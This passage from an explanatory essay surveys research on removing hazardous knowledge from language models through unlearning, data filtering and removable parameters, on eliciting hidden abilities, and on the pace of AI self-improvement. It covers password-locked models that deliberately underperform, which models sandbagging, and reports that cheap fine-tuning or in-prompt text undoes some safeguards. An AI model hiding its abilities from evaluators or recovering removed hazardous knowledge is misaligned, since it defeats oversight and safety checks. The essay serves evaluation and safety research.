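O'Brien and colleagues found another sign of hidden knowledge when they tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text. Its effect quickly wore off when they trained the models further on encyclopedia text unrelated to the hazardous subject. The models are very unlikely to have learned the missing facts from that text. Models that had never trained on the hazardous text didn't improve in the same way.

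*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that unlearning can make previously inactive parameters act as suppressors. If so, the knowledge stays in the model, and anything that disturbs the suppressors can bring it back. That possibility also makes it harder for evaluators to find out what a model can do.

### Distilling an altered model

Lee and colleagues found that much of the knowledge still hidden in a model after unlearning does not transfer through distillation. They applied unlearning to a model, then trained a new, randomly initialized network to copy its outputs. When the removed subject was Korean, for example, the altered model no longer wrote useful Korean, so the new network could learn little Korean from its outputs. In some tests, the new network relearned the removed subject about as slowly as one trained without it from the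 start.

This method requires labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the training data, but training a new network takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues reduced the computation by damaging the altered model and then repairing it through distillation. The damaged parameters are (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*, where θ is the altered model's parameters and *N* is random noise. When α is 0, the parameters don't change, and when α and β are both 1, noise replaces them entirely. At the strongest setting they used, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

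The results were less impressive on WMDP. The method slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, but lowered its MMLU score by an average of 4.88 per cent, a trade-off no better than that of some other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015 per cent as much as Google used to train it. That is plausible, but they haven't shown that more text would improve the trade-off.

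### Filtering the training data

Developers can also keep hazardous text out of training, so that there is nothing to remove afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter had two steps:

1. A program searched each document for key terms drawn from a collection of 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90 per cent of the training documents had too few of these terms to need checking, so the program kept them.
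2. A small language model examined the rest and rejected those it judged hazardous.

The strictest version skipped the second step and discarded every document that the first had flagged, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The checking in the second step took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that required them to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

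The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous text, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models protected by later changes could withstand. That is still a small amount of training in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting suitable text would be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP questions and data cost over $200,000 to make. If they are right, filtering protects best against the use of knowledge that is hard to find or needs an expert to select it.

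Anthropic's early results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reduced a model's WMDP accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Assuming the model guessed when it didn't know an answer, it knew about 12 per cent of the answers before filtering and 8 per cent afterwards. Its other scores did not fall significantly, although filtering too aggressively harmed its performance, mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

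Chen and colleagues also found that it is hard to tell in advance which filter will work well. Their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on every document, so they used it only to double-check what a less demanding classifier had flagged. Adding this check slightly raised the model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. Outsiders know little about how well such filters work in commercial models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the training data of an open model, but also quoted Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's coauthors, on the companies' secrecy.

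### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology, as a safer substitute for removing dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens from the training data because a harmless article about farming may contain one sentence about a disease. Removing the whole article would waste useful text, and keeping it would leave the disease sentence in.

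With medical tokens removed from its training data, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about a 30th. Prediction improves slowly as compute increases, so these fractions make the loss look larger than it is. But the filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while getting only slightly worse at biology.

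Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for filtering documents over unlearning than O'Brien and colleagues did. At the largest model size, a model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much retraining to regain its medical knowledge as one altered with RMU, while a model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much. The advantage of filtering documents therefore ranges from slight to more than tenfold, depending on the subject, the model and the unlearning method.

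Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made a model better at learning which questions to refuse. After training to refuse medical questions, the filtered model refused twice as many new ones as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. It could apparently tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is all this task required. Document filtering did not have this benefit, as the model trained that way refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

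### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Filtering depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien's hazardous-biology classifier caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A less aggressive filter would discard less harmless text but let more hazardous documents through.

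Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, instead let a model learn the hazardous subject in a place where they could later delete it. They reserved a small share of the parameters in each layer and trained the model as follows:

1. On text labelled as hazardous, training changes only the reserved parameters.
2. On text labelled as safe, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
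3. On unlabelled text, training can change everything.
4. At the end, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The method tolerates some missing labels. Once the reserved parameters have started to specialise in biology, for example, unlabelled biology text mostly changes those parameters too, so deleting them removes much of what the model learned from it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) had shown that an earlier version of the method could work in a model with 700 million parameters. After deletion and some retraining, the model's prediction error rose by 0.182 on hazardous biology and by only 0.032 on general text.

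Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and then removed biology. They measured how much biology text each version needed to match a model that had trained on everything:

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 |
| Reserved parameters | 92 |

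Reserving parameters gave as much protection as the stricter filter while keeping more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. This method needed about 6 per cent more training compute to reach the same general performance.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects. They gave each layer four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Text on one of these subjects always trains that subject's module but only sometimes changes the rest of the network. A developer can later switch any combination of the four on or off, which gives 16 possible models from a single training run. For example, the developer could give a virologist access to the virology module but withhold it from the public.

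The modules worked about as well as filtering when every document had a label, and better when Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data. In the half-labelled test, the network with its modules off predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training. A filtered model did as well as an ordinary model after 85 per cent, because the unlabelled half had gone into its general parameters. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its best models, and warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

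### Whether a model can work out what is missing

Filtering training data has so far impaired larger models more than smaller ones. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues in models of up to 5 billion. One might expect the opposite if general reasoning could make up for the missing knowledge. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn things specific to a subject, which requires text about that subject.

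Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models, which learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They trained models of different sizes with and without viral proteins. When they left out viral proteins, increasing the size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters gave 99 per cent of the usual improvement in predicting how mutations affect non-viral proteins, but only 36 per cent for viral ones. When they removed only certain families of viruses, predictions worsened mainly for those families, so the models did not readily generalise from the remaining families to the missing ones.

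This supports the third premise, but the protection was cheap to undo. Training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80, and most such sequences are public. Further training on non-viral proteins also restored some of the performance, so the skill transferred a little.

None of these experiments gave a strong reasoner time to think. The models were small, and the tests mostly measured how well they predicted text or proteins. Someone who has forgotten multiplication but can still add could work out 23 × 17 by adding 23 seventeen times, but reasoning alone wouldn't recover most experimental results. To test the third premise properly, researchers would have to train a filtered model to reason well, then give it more and more time on questions about the missing subject. If its scores rose on general principles but stayed flat on measurements, the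 premise would hold only for the measurements.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A model that can't work out a removed fact can still use it if a user supplies it in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues illustrate this in *UnUnlearning* (2024) with a model that knows about cats, size and stripes. After the developer removes all knowledge of tigers, a user writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could also remove knowledge of stripes, but then the model would know less about zebras.

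The second and third premises are therefore in tension. If developers remove only the dangerous idea, someone can reassemble it from its remaining parts, but removing those parts too damages everything else that uses them. Better unlearning wouldn't help, because a model never trained on anything about tigers would have the same weakness. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

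They argue from examples and report no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues later tested the idea by writing 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and giving the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the passages and trained the models further on hazardous text.

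However, O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the passage in front of them. The results show that filtered models could find an answer on the page, which is much easier than using an unfamiliar subject to solve a new problem. A passage can define a tiger in one sentence, but a scientific subject may take years to learn. When Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered medical questions, they could repeat medical terms from the question but almost always misused them.

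A subject may also be too large to fit in a prompt. The documents O'Brien and colleagues used for further training total about 150 million tokens, and a model without knowledge of the subject may be unable to identify the ones it needs. The model adds less to what the user could do alone if the user has to find the right paper, but filtering offers much less protection if the model can find it unaided.

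Models have become much better at research with search tools since these experiments. O'Brien later wrote that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as capabilities improve. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also block dangerous requests and control which documents the model can reach. For example, it could give approved scientists a separate library of hazardous research. Nobody can enforce such limits on an open model once people have downloaded it, so filtering matters most for open models, but its weaknesses are also hardest to make up for there.

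### Which dangers depend on facts

Biology is the most promising subject for removal. Much of it consists of measurements and exceptions that nobody can derive from general principles, and the important ones may appear in few documents. Chemistry is probably less promising, because a model that knows the general theory can work out more of what is missing. Practical laboratory skill also matters in both subjects, but the WMDP benchmark doesn't measure it, and it may be hard to learn from text.

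Finding flaws in software depends much more on general skill. The most important facts are in the program, which the model can read. The model has to follow what the code does, compare that with what its author intended and test whether the difference matters. Programmers use the same skills to fix bugs, so removing them would make the model bad at programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists separating offensive from defensive cybersecurity as an open problem.

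Cryptography has the same difficulty. The attack that Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK extended well-known mathematical tools, so a developer would have had to remove much ordinary mathematics to prevent it. Deleting papers about HAWK would have made little difference if the model could still read the design.

Harmful behaviour can depend on even less specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models safer. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as insulting people. Any model that knows a language well has the words to insult someone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

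For software, then, the first premise is the weakest, and a low score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions is poor evidence of safety. Roland and colleagues' results for their cybersecurity module are also poor evidence, because switching it off made their model worse at predicting research papers on the subject, but they didn't test whether it became worse at finding flaws. An experimenter could test this by giving the model the same unfamiliar programs with the module on and off. If it found nearly as many flaws with the module off, the developer would have removed knowledge of what people write about hacking but not the ability to hack.

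## Bringing out what a model can already do

A low test score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The network that seemed to have forgotten Korean still held much of the language, and an unaltered model can also fail at something it could do with a different prompt, more time or a search tool. If a model solves 40 per cent of a set of problems, that score is a lower limit on its ability, unless it memorised or guessed some of the answers. It might solve some of the other 60 per cent under different conditions. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to perform as well as it can.

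*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well, even if the usual prompt doesn't. Asking it to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since the right prompt may be one that nobody has tried. It also excludes whatever users can add, although someone who wants a translation would be willing to paste in the dictionary.

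### Three ways to fall short

A model may fail because it never stored the necessary facts, doesn't retrieve them, or combines them incorrectly. Suppose someone asks how old the Duke of Wellington was when Napoleon died. Wellington was born on 1 May 1769 and Napoleon died on 5 May 1821, so the answer is 52.

A small model may never have learned when Wellington was born. It then needs a biography in the prompt or a search tool, because it can't work out the date from other facts it has learned, even if it reasons for an hour.

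A larger model may give the right date when asked directly, but still answer "50" if it has to state the age at once. It may do better with more time to think or a prompt to write down both men's dates first. Similarly, Gemini listed the kings of Nepal before naming the tenth.

A model may also recall that Napoleon and Wellington were both born in 1769 and that Napoleon died at 51, and conclude that Wellington was 51 at the time too. Each fact is correct, but Napoleon died before his August birthday, and Wellington had already turned 52. The model needs further training on problems like this, or a tool that calculates with dates, rather than more documents.

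An experimenter can usually tell which problem a model has by asking for each fact separately and then supplying the facts. If the model can't give Wellington's birth date, it probably never stored it. If it can give the date but gets his age right only when the prompt includes the date, it was failing to retrieve it. If it still gets the age wrong, it is combining the facts badly. This test is imperfect because supplying a fact also tells the model that the fact matters, which was the difficulty with KRUX.

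### When the parts work but the whole does not

A model can fail completely at combining skills it has mastered separately. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each.

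Qu then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding only fully correct solutions. Two of them never improved, because they had no successes to learn from. The third had solved six of 2,000 practice problems at least once, which was enough for reinforcement learning to raise its success rate to an average of 48 per cent. When Qu trained the models on 300 worked examples of mixed problems beforehand, reinforcement learning raised all three to between 87 and 99 per cent.

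Practising skills separately is often not enough in mathematics either. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a model good at individual skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. *Composition-RL* (2026) had more success by training models on pairs of linked problems, where the answer to one was needed to solve the other. On chains of three problems, a model with 30 billion parameters got 78 per cent right after this training and 58 per cent after training on single problems.

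### Pass@k and what reinforcement learning adds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They often test this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a pass@1 of 5 per cent would then have a pass@10 of 40 per cent and a pass@100 of 99.4 per cent.

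Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models, the versions before this training, overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a base model with 32 billion parameters could solve about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

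Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises the chance to 80 per cent on 60 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40. The average score on one attempt rises from 5 to 48 per cent, but the share of problems the model can be expected to solve at least once in 100 attempts falls from about 99 to 60 per cent.

Yue and colleagues inferred that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities and can narrow their range. They also found that the base models gave high probability to the kinds of solutions the trained models wrote. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every *k*. The researchers left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually do the same.

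### Lucky guesses

Some of the base models' success at large *k* may be luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 64 per cent chance of including the right answer. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) therefore propose counting a problem as solved only if the model succeeds in a minimum share of its attempts.

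In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. When both had to be right, the trained model beat its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every *k* up to 1,024. On three other tests, it gained little or nothing.

But guessing doesn't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They also read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics questions that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Lucky guesses probably inflate base models' AIME scores, but many of the models' rare successes come from sound reasoning.

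### Problems the base model never solved

Standard reinforcement learning has trouble with problems that a model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this kind of training usually compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt in the group fails, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them.

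Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, avoided this by rewarding partial success first. They used puzzles in an invented programming language that a four-billion-parameter model could not solve in 128 attempts each. They first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, and later only when the program passed all of them. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more training steps, then quickly rose to nearly 100 per cent.

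The base model had failed 12,800 times on the 100 test puzzles, which suggests an average success rate below about 1 in 4,000, though not necessarily zero. If nobody could realistically have got the solutions by asking the base model repeatedly, the ability is new for practical purposes, even if training only made a very rare success common. In another group of tasks, however, Sun and colleagues found that trained models coped with harder or combined versions of familiar problems but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of strategy.

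Reinforcement learning may give a model some abilities while removing others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed 256 times before training. After training, the model could solve some of them, but it could no longer solve a larger number of other problems.

They blame the choice of practice problems. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it in 256, so more practice on it can't raise pass@256. It does make the model's solutions less varied, which can eliminate rare ways of solving other problems. Chen and colleagues therefore gave most weight to problems that the model had failed all eight times. It could learn from these because their method penalises failed attempts directly instead of comparing them with each other. The table shows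 the percentage of AIME 2025 problems solved:

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.4 | 26.4 | 53.3 |
| After a standard method | 10.8 | 26.3 | 46.7 |
| After focusing on unsolved problems | 9.9 | 32.0 | 63.3 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the figures in the last column correspond to 16, 14 and 19 problems. On two larger tests, the new method roughly matched the base model at 256 attempts. The method clearly helped the model keep its range, but the evidence that it extended that range is weaker.

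A few solutions from a stronger model may help more. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues selected 20 problems near the limit of a model's ability and trained the model on the stronger model's solutions before further reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The stronger model may have supplied the missing methods, so this result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

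Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with two to ten steps, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 on such problems but not pass@128. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 steps, just beyond the original range, raised pass@128 on longer problems. The models could also learn to solve problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, but only if about 1 per cent of their pretraining examples used it.

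Both sides of the dispute therefore seem right about different problems. Reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability where a model already succeeds fairly often. It can also produce new combinations of skills when the model has the parts and gets some reward for combining them. In either case, the trained model contains compiled search, in that it now does reliably what once took many attempts. But these experiments used models with at most about 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning in the largest models.

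### How much a finished model can gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to improve a model after its initial training. It compares these methods by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute an unimproved model would need to do equally well. For example, if adding a search tool improves a model as much as training it with 20 times more compute, the tool's gain is 20.

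| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About the same |
| Prompting it to reason step by step | More than 9 | 10 times |
| Having it work as an agent that tries and revises solutions | More than 10 | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | More than 26 | 200 times |

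Most of the improvements had gains of more than five, and any extra training usually took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for the original training. But each figure applies only to particular tests. A calculator can improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times more training would, though it doesn't help with history. More training tends to help with both. The survey also predates models trained to reason before they answer, so a prompt to think step by step would probably add less today.

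In newer measurements by Chen and colleagues, the base model solved 7.4 per cent of the AIME problems with one attempt and 53.3 per cent with 256, without any change to its parameters. But that gain is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer among the 256. Some of what reinforcement learning adds may also be better presentation, because the base model's scores rose on every test when Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box.

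*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) varies both the number of attempts a model gets and the number of searches it can make in each attempt, because more attempts can't always make up for too few searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model may first have to look up who directed the film and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, trying again won't help unless it remembers or guesses the missing fact.

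Their model solved 77 of 100 such questions before reinforcement learning and 81 afterwards, with 64 attempts at each question and up to five searches per attempt. It gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. A version trained to imitate correct searches solved 73. Both kinds of training used the same 200 practice questions, so how a model learns from its examples seems to matter as well as what they contain.

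### Restoring hidden abilities

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how hard it is to bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't show. They trained models to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to restore the original performance without the password. In programming and mathematics, further training on a single good solution often restored most of that performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one group of problems also restored performance on others.

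A model can't learn to program from a single solution, so the skill must already have been stored in its parameters. Rapid relearning after unlearning also suggests that the skill was still there. Without good examples, Greenblatt and colleagues could often restore the skill through reinforcement learning, provided they could recognise good answers and the model's first attempts weren't too poor.

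These abilities may have been unusually easy to recover. The researchers mostly hid them with a little extra training, which probably left the underlying skills intact. Poor examples restored only part of the performance, and evaluators may be unable to write good ones if a model is better at the task than they are. The experiments also involved skills the model had already assembled. Two of Qu's models had both operations ready to use, but reinforcement learning could not get them to combine the operations without examples.

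### What evaluators should conclude from a failed test

How much effort evaluators need to bring out a dangerous ability depends on what the ability consists of. If it is mostly stored knowledge, whether facts or practised methods, a modest effort should reveal most of it, such as trying several prompts, giving the model some time to think and training it on a few good examples. Further effort should bring smaller gains, because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact it never stored, however long it thinks. Evaluators should also supply relevant documents, since users can do the same.

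If the ability depends mostly on reasoning, performance may keep rising with more attempts, longer thinking and better tools. Suppose a model has a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking into a computer system on each attempt. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 95 per cent chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who makes 1,000 has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. The attacker will also know which attempt worked, but someone with 1,000 proposed laboratory procedures would have to test them to find the one that works. Pass@1,000 is therefore a much weaker measure of the danger in the laboratory case.

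For such abilities, evaluators can't establish what a model can do from a single test. They can measure how performance changes between one, ten and 100 attempts, with different amounts of thinking time and different tools, and estimate what more attempts, time or tools would add. Even if performance stays flat, further training could still produce a sudden improvement. The model that Sun and colleagues trained had almost no success for hundreds of training steps before it learned to solve nearly every puzzle.

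Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protections introduced before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The buffer should probably be larger for abilities that depend on reasoning, such as finding flaws in software, because tests are more likely to underestimate them. Open models also need a larger buffer, since anyone can keep improving them after release.

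## How fast AI could improve itself

Developers already use AI models to help build better ones, and if each model does this work better than the last, progress could keep speeding up. How much it speeds up depends partly on whether capability comes mostly from reasoning or from knowledge. If it comes mostly from reasoning, a model that reasons well might quickly find better ways to reason and build them into its successor. But if a better model mainly needs more knowledge, someone has to gather it, which may take years of experiments however well the model reasons. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, would then last much longer.

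### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI risk researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI would at some point start improving its own methods of thinking and surpass everyone else within weeks or even hours. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An owner who spends the interest keeps receiving the same $10 each year, but one who buys more bonds with it receives growing payments. Scientists have added to human knowledge for centuries with brains that stayed much the same, whereas an AI that improved its own design would become better at finding the next improvement.

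Yudkowsky accepted that self-improvement could also stall. Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, improved some of them and then ran out of improvements. In a nuclear chain reaction, a tiny difference determines whether the reaction grows or dies out. After 10,000 rounds, 1,000 neutrons become about 400,000 if each leads to 1.0006 more on average, but only two or three are left if each leads to 0.9994. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would almost certainly die out or explode, because steady growth requires returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

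Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) attributes the disagreement to different estimates of how many powerful insights into thinking in general remain undiscovered. Hanson expected few, because research finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He thought superintelligent machines would owe their abilities mainly to computing power and an enormous amount of specific knowledge and skills. People and machines throughout the economy would develop these, so no single team could easily overtake everyone else. He agreed, however, that an economy run by AI could grow much faster than today's.

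Hanson cited Lenat, who had concluded from Eurisko that programs learn slowly because they know too little, and had started Cyc to fix that. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained hardly any real knowledge. Replacing its English words with random symbols would make it almost useless, he argued, whereas Deep Blue would play the same chess after such a change. Hanson answered that replacing a person's words with random symbols would also ruin their ability to hold a conversation.

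*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, concludes that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, because language models don't need its contents. But a contributor to the same discussion said Hanson was right about human content, since the leading systems learned mostly by imitating people. Language models therefore partly support both views.

### What gave humans their lead

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet chimpanzees have nothing like science or industry. If a modest change in brain design made such a difference, a modest change in an AI's design might too.

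The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success mainly to techniques accumulated over many generations, which no individual could work out alone. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people ate safely. They apparently didn't know how to prepare it to limit a substance that destroys vitamin B1, and they wasted away despite eating plenty of it.

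Henrich illustrates the power of copying with two imaginary populations, Geniuses and Butterflies. Each Genius has a 10 per cent chance of inventing a useful device in a lifetime, but only one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has a 0.1 per cent chance and ten friends. Members of both groups have a 50 per cent chance of learning how to make the device from any friend who has it. In the long run, about 18 per cent of Geniuses will have the device, compared with 99.9 per cent of Butterflies.

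The obvious reply is that only humans could accumulate this culture. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has access to it and still doesn't learn to read, so something about the human brain must matter. Hanson answered that culture gives little benefit until a species has enough support for it, such as language and free hands, so a small difference could eventually have enormous effects.

A 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues helps to reconcile these views. Children of about two and a half did roughly as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. So the human brain did change in an important way, but much of the benefit may have come from learning what others knew. Language models can already learn from most of what people have written, so the human case is weak evidence that AI will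 make a similar jump, though it doesn't rule out a different kind.

### When improvement feeds on itself

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the dispute easier to test. An intelligence explosion is the process, proposed by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, in which machines design better machines until they far exceed human intelligence. To Yudkowsky, the key quantity was the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more mental work an AI can do after using some of its mental work to improve its hardware or methods. He wanted each side to draw the curve of returns it expected, so that the curve could be tested against historical evidence.

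Researchers now often describe these returns with a single number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Efficiency doubles when a developer needs half as much computation to reach a given level of ability.

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9.5 and 7.6 months. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years, so something else would have to stop the process. If *r* is 0.75, the doublings take 12, 15 and 19 months, and progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

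*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated *r* from the growth in published papers and in software efficiency. Its central estimates were above 1, including 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, but the uncertainty was large. Counting papers also misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a type of connection between layers in language models that was heavily inspired by work on computer vision.

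These estimates cover a period when researchers' computing power for experiments was also growing. An AI that improves only its software is limited to the chips it already has. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the effect of research inputs. Without growth in computing power, their estimates of *r* fall to about a third of their original values, or 0.63 and 0.42, and self-improvement slows down instead of accelerating.

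### Waiting for experiments

Suppose a research project spends 70 per cent of its time on thinking and 30 per cent waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 37 per cent of the original time, making it 2.7 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time, the experiments would still take 30 per cent of the original time, so the project could never go more than 3.3 times faster.

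But a researcher who thinks harder may need fewer experiments. If better planning lets her skip half of them, the limit rises to 6.7. So the forecast depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If thinking becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money will increase its ratio of thinking to experiments by σ per cent. The usual formula for the speed of research is (0.7*T*^ρ + 0.3*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *T* and *E* are the amounts of thinking and experimentation relative to today, and ρ is 1 − 1/σ. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *T*^0.7 × *E*^0.3. The waiting-time calculation is the case where σ is 0.5.

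This table shows how much faster research would go if the amount of thinking increased and the amount of experimentation stayed the same:

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times more thinking | 1,000 times more | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.83 | 4.5 | 41 | about 410 |
| 1 | 5 | 126 | no limit |
| 2 | 6.3 | 503 | no limit |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the formula with an elasticity (σ) of 1. Its weight of 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending, which is about 70 per cent in US data. A thousandfold increase in thinking then speeds up research 126-fold, compared with only 3.3-fold if the elasticity is 0.5 and the weights stay the same. For a tenfold increase, the speed-ups are 5-fold and 2.7-fold, a difference that would be hard to detect in messy historical data.

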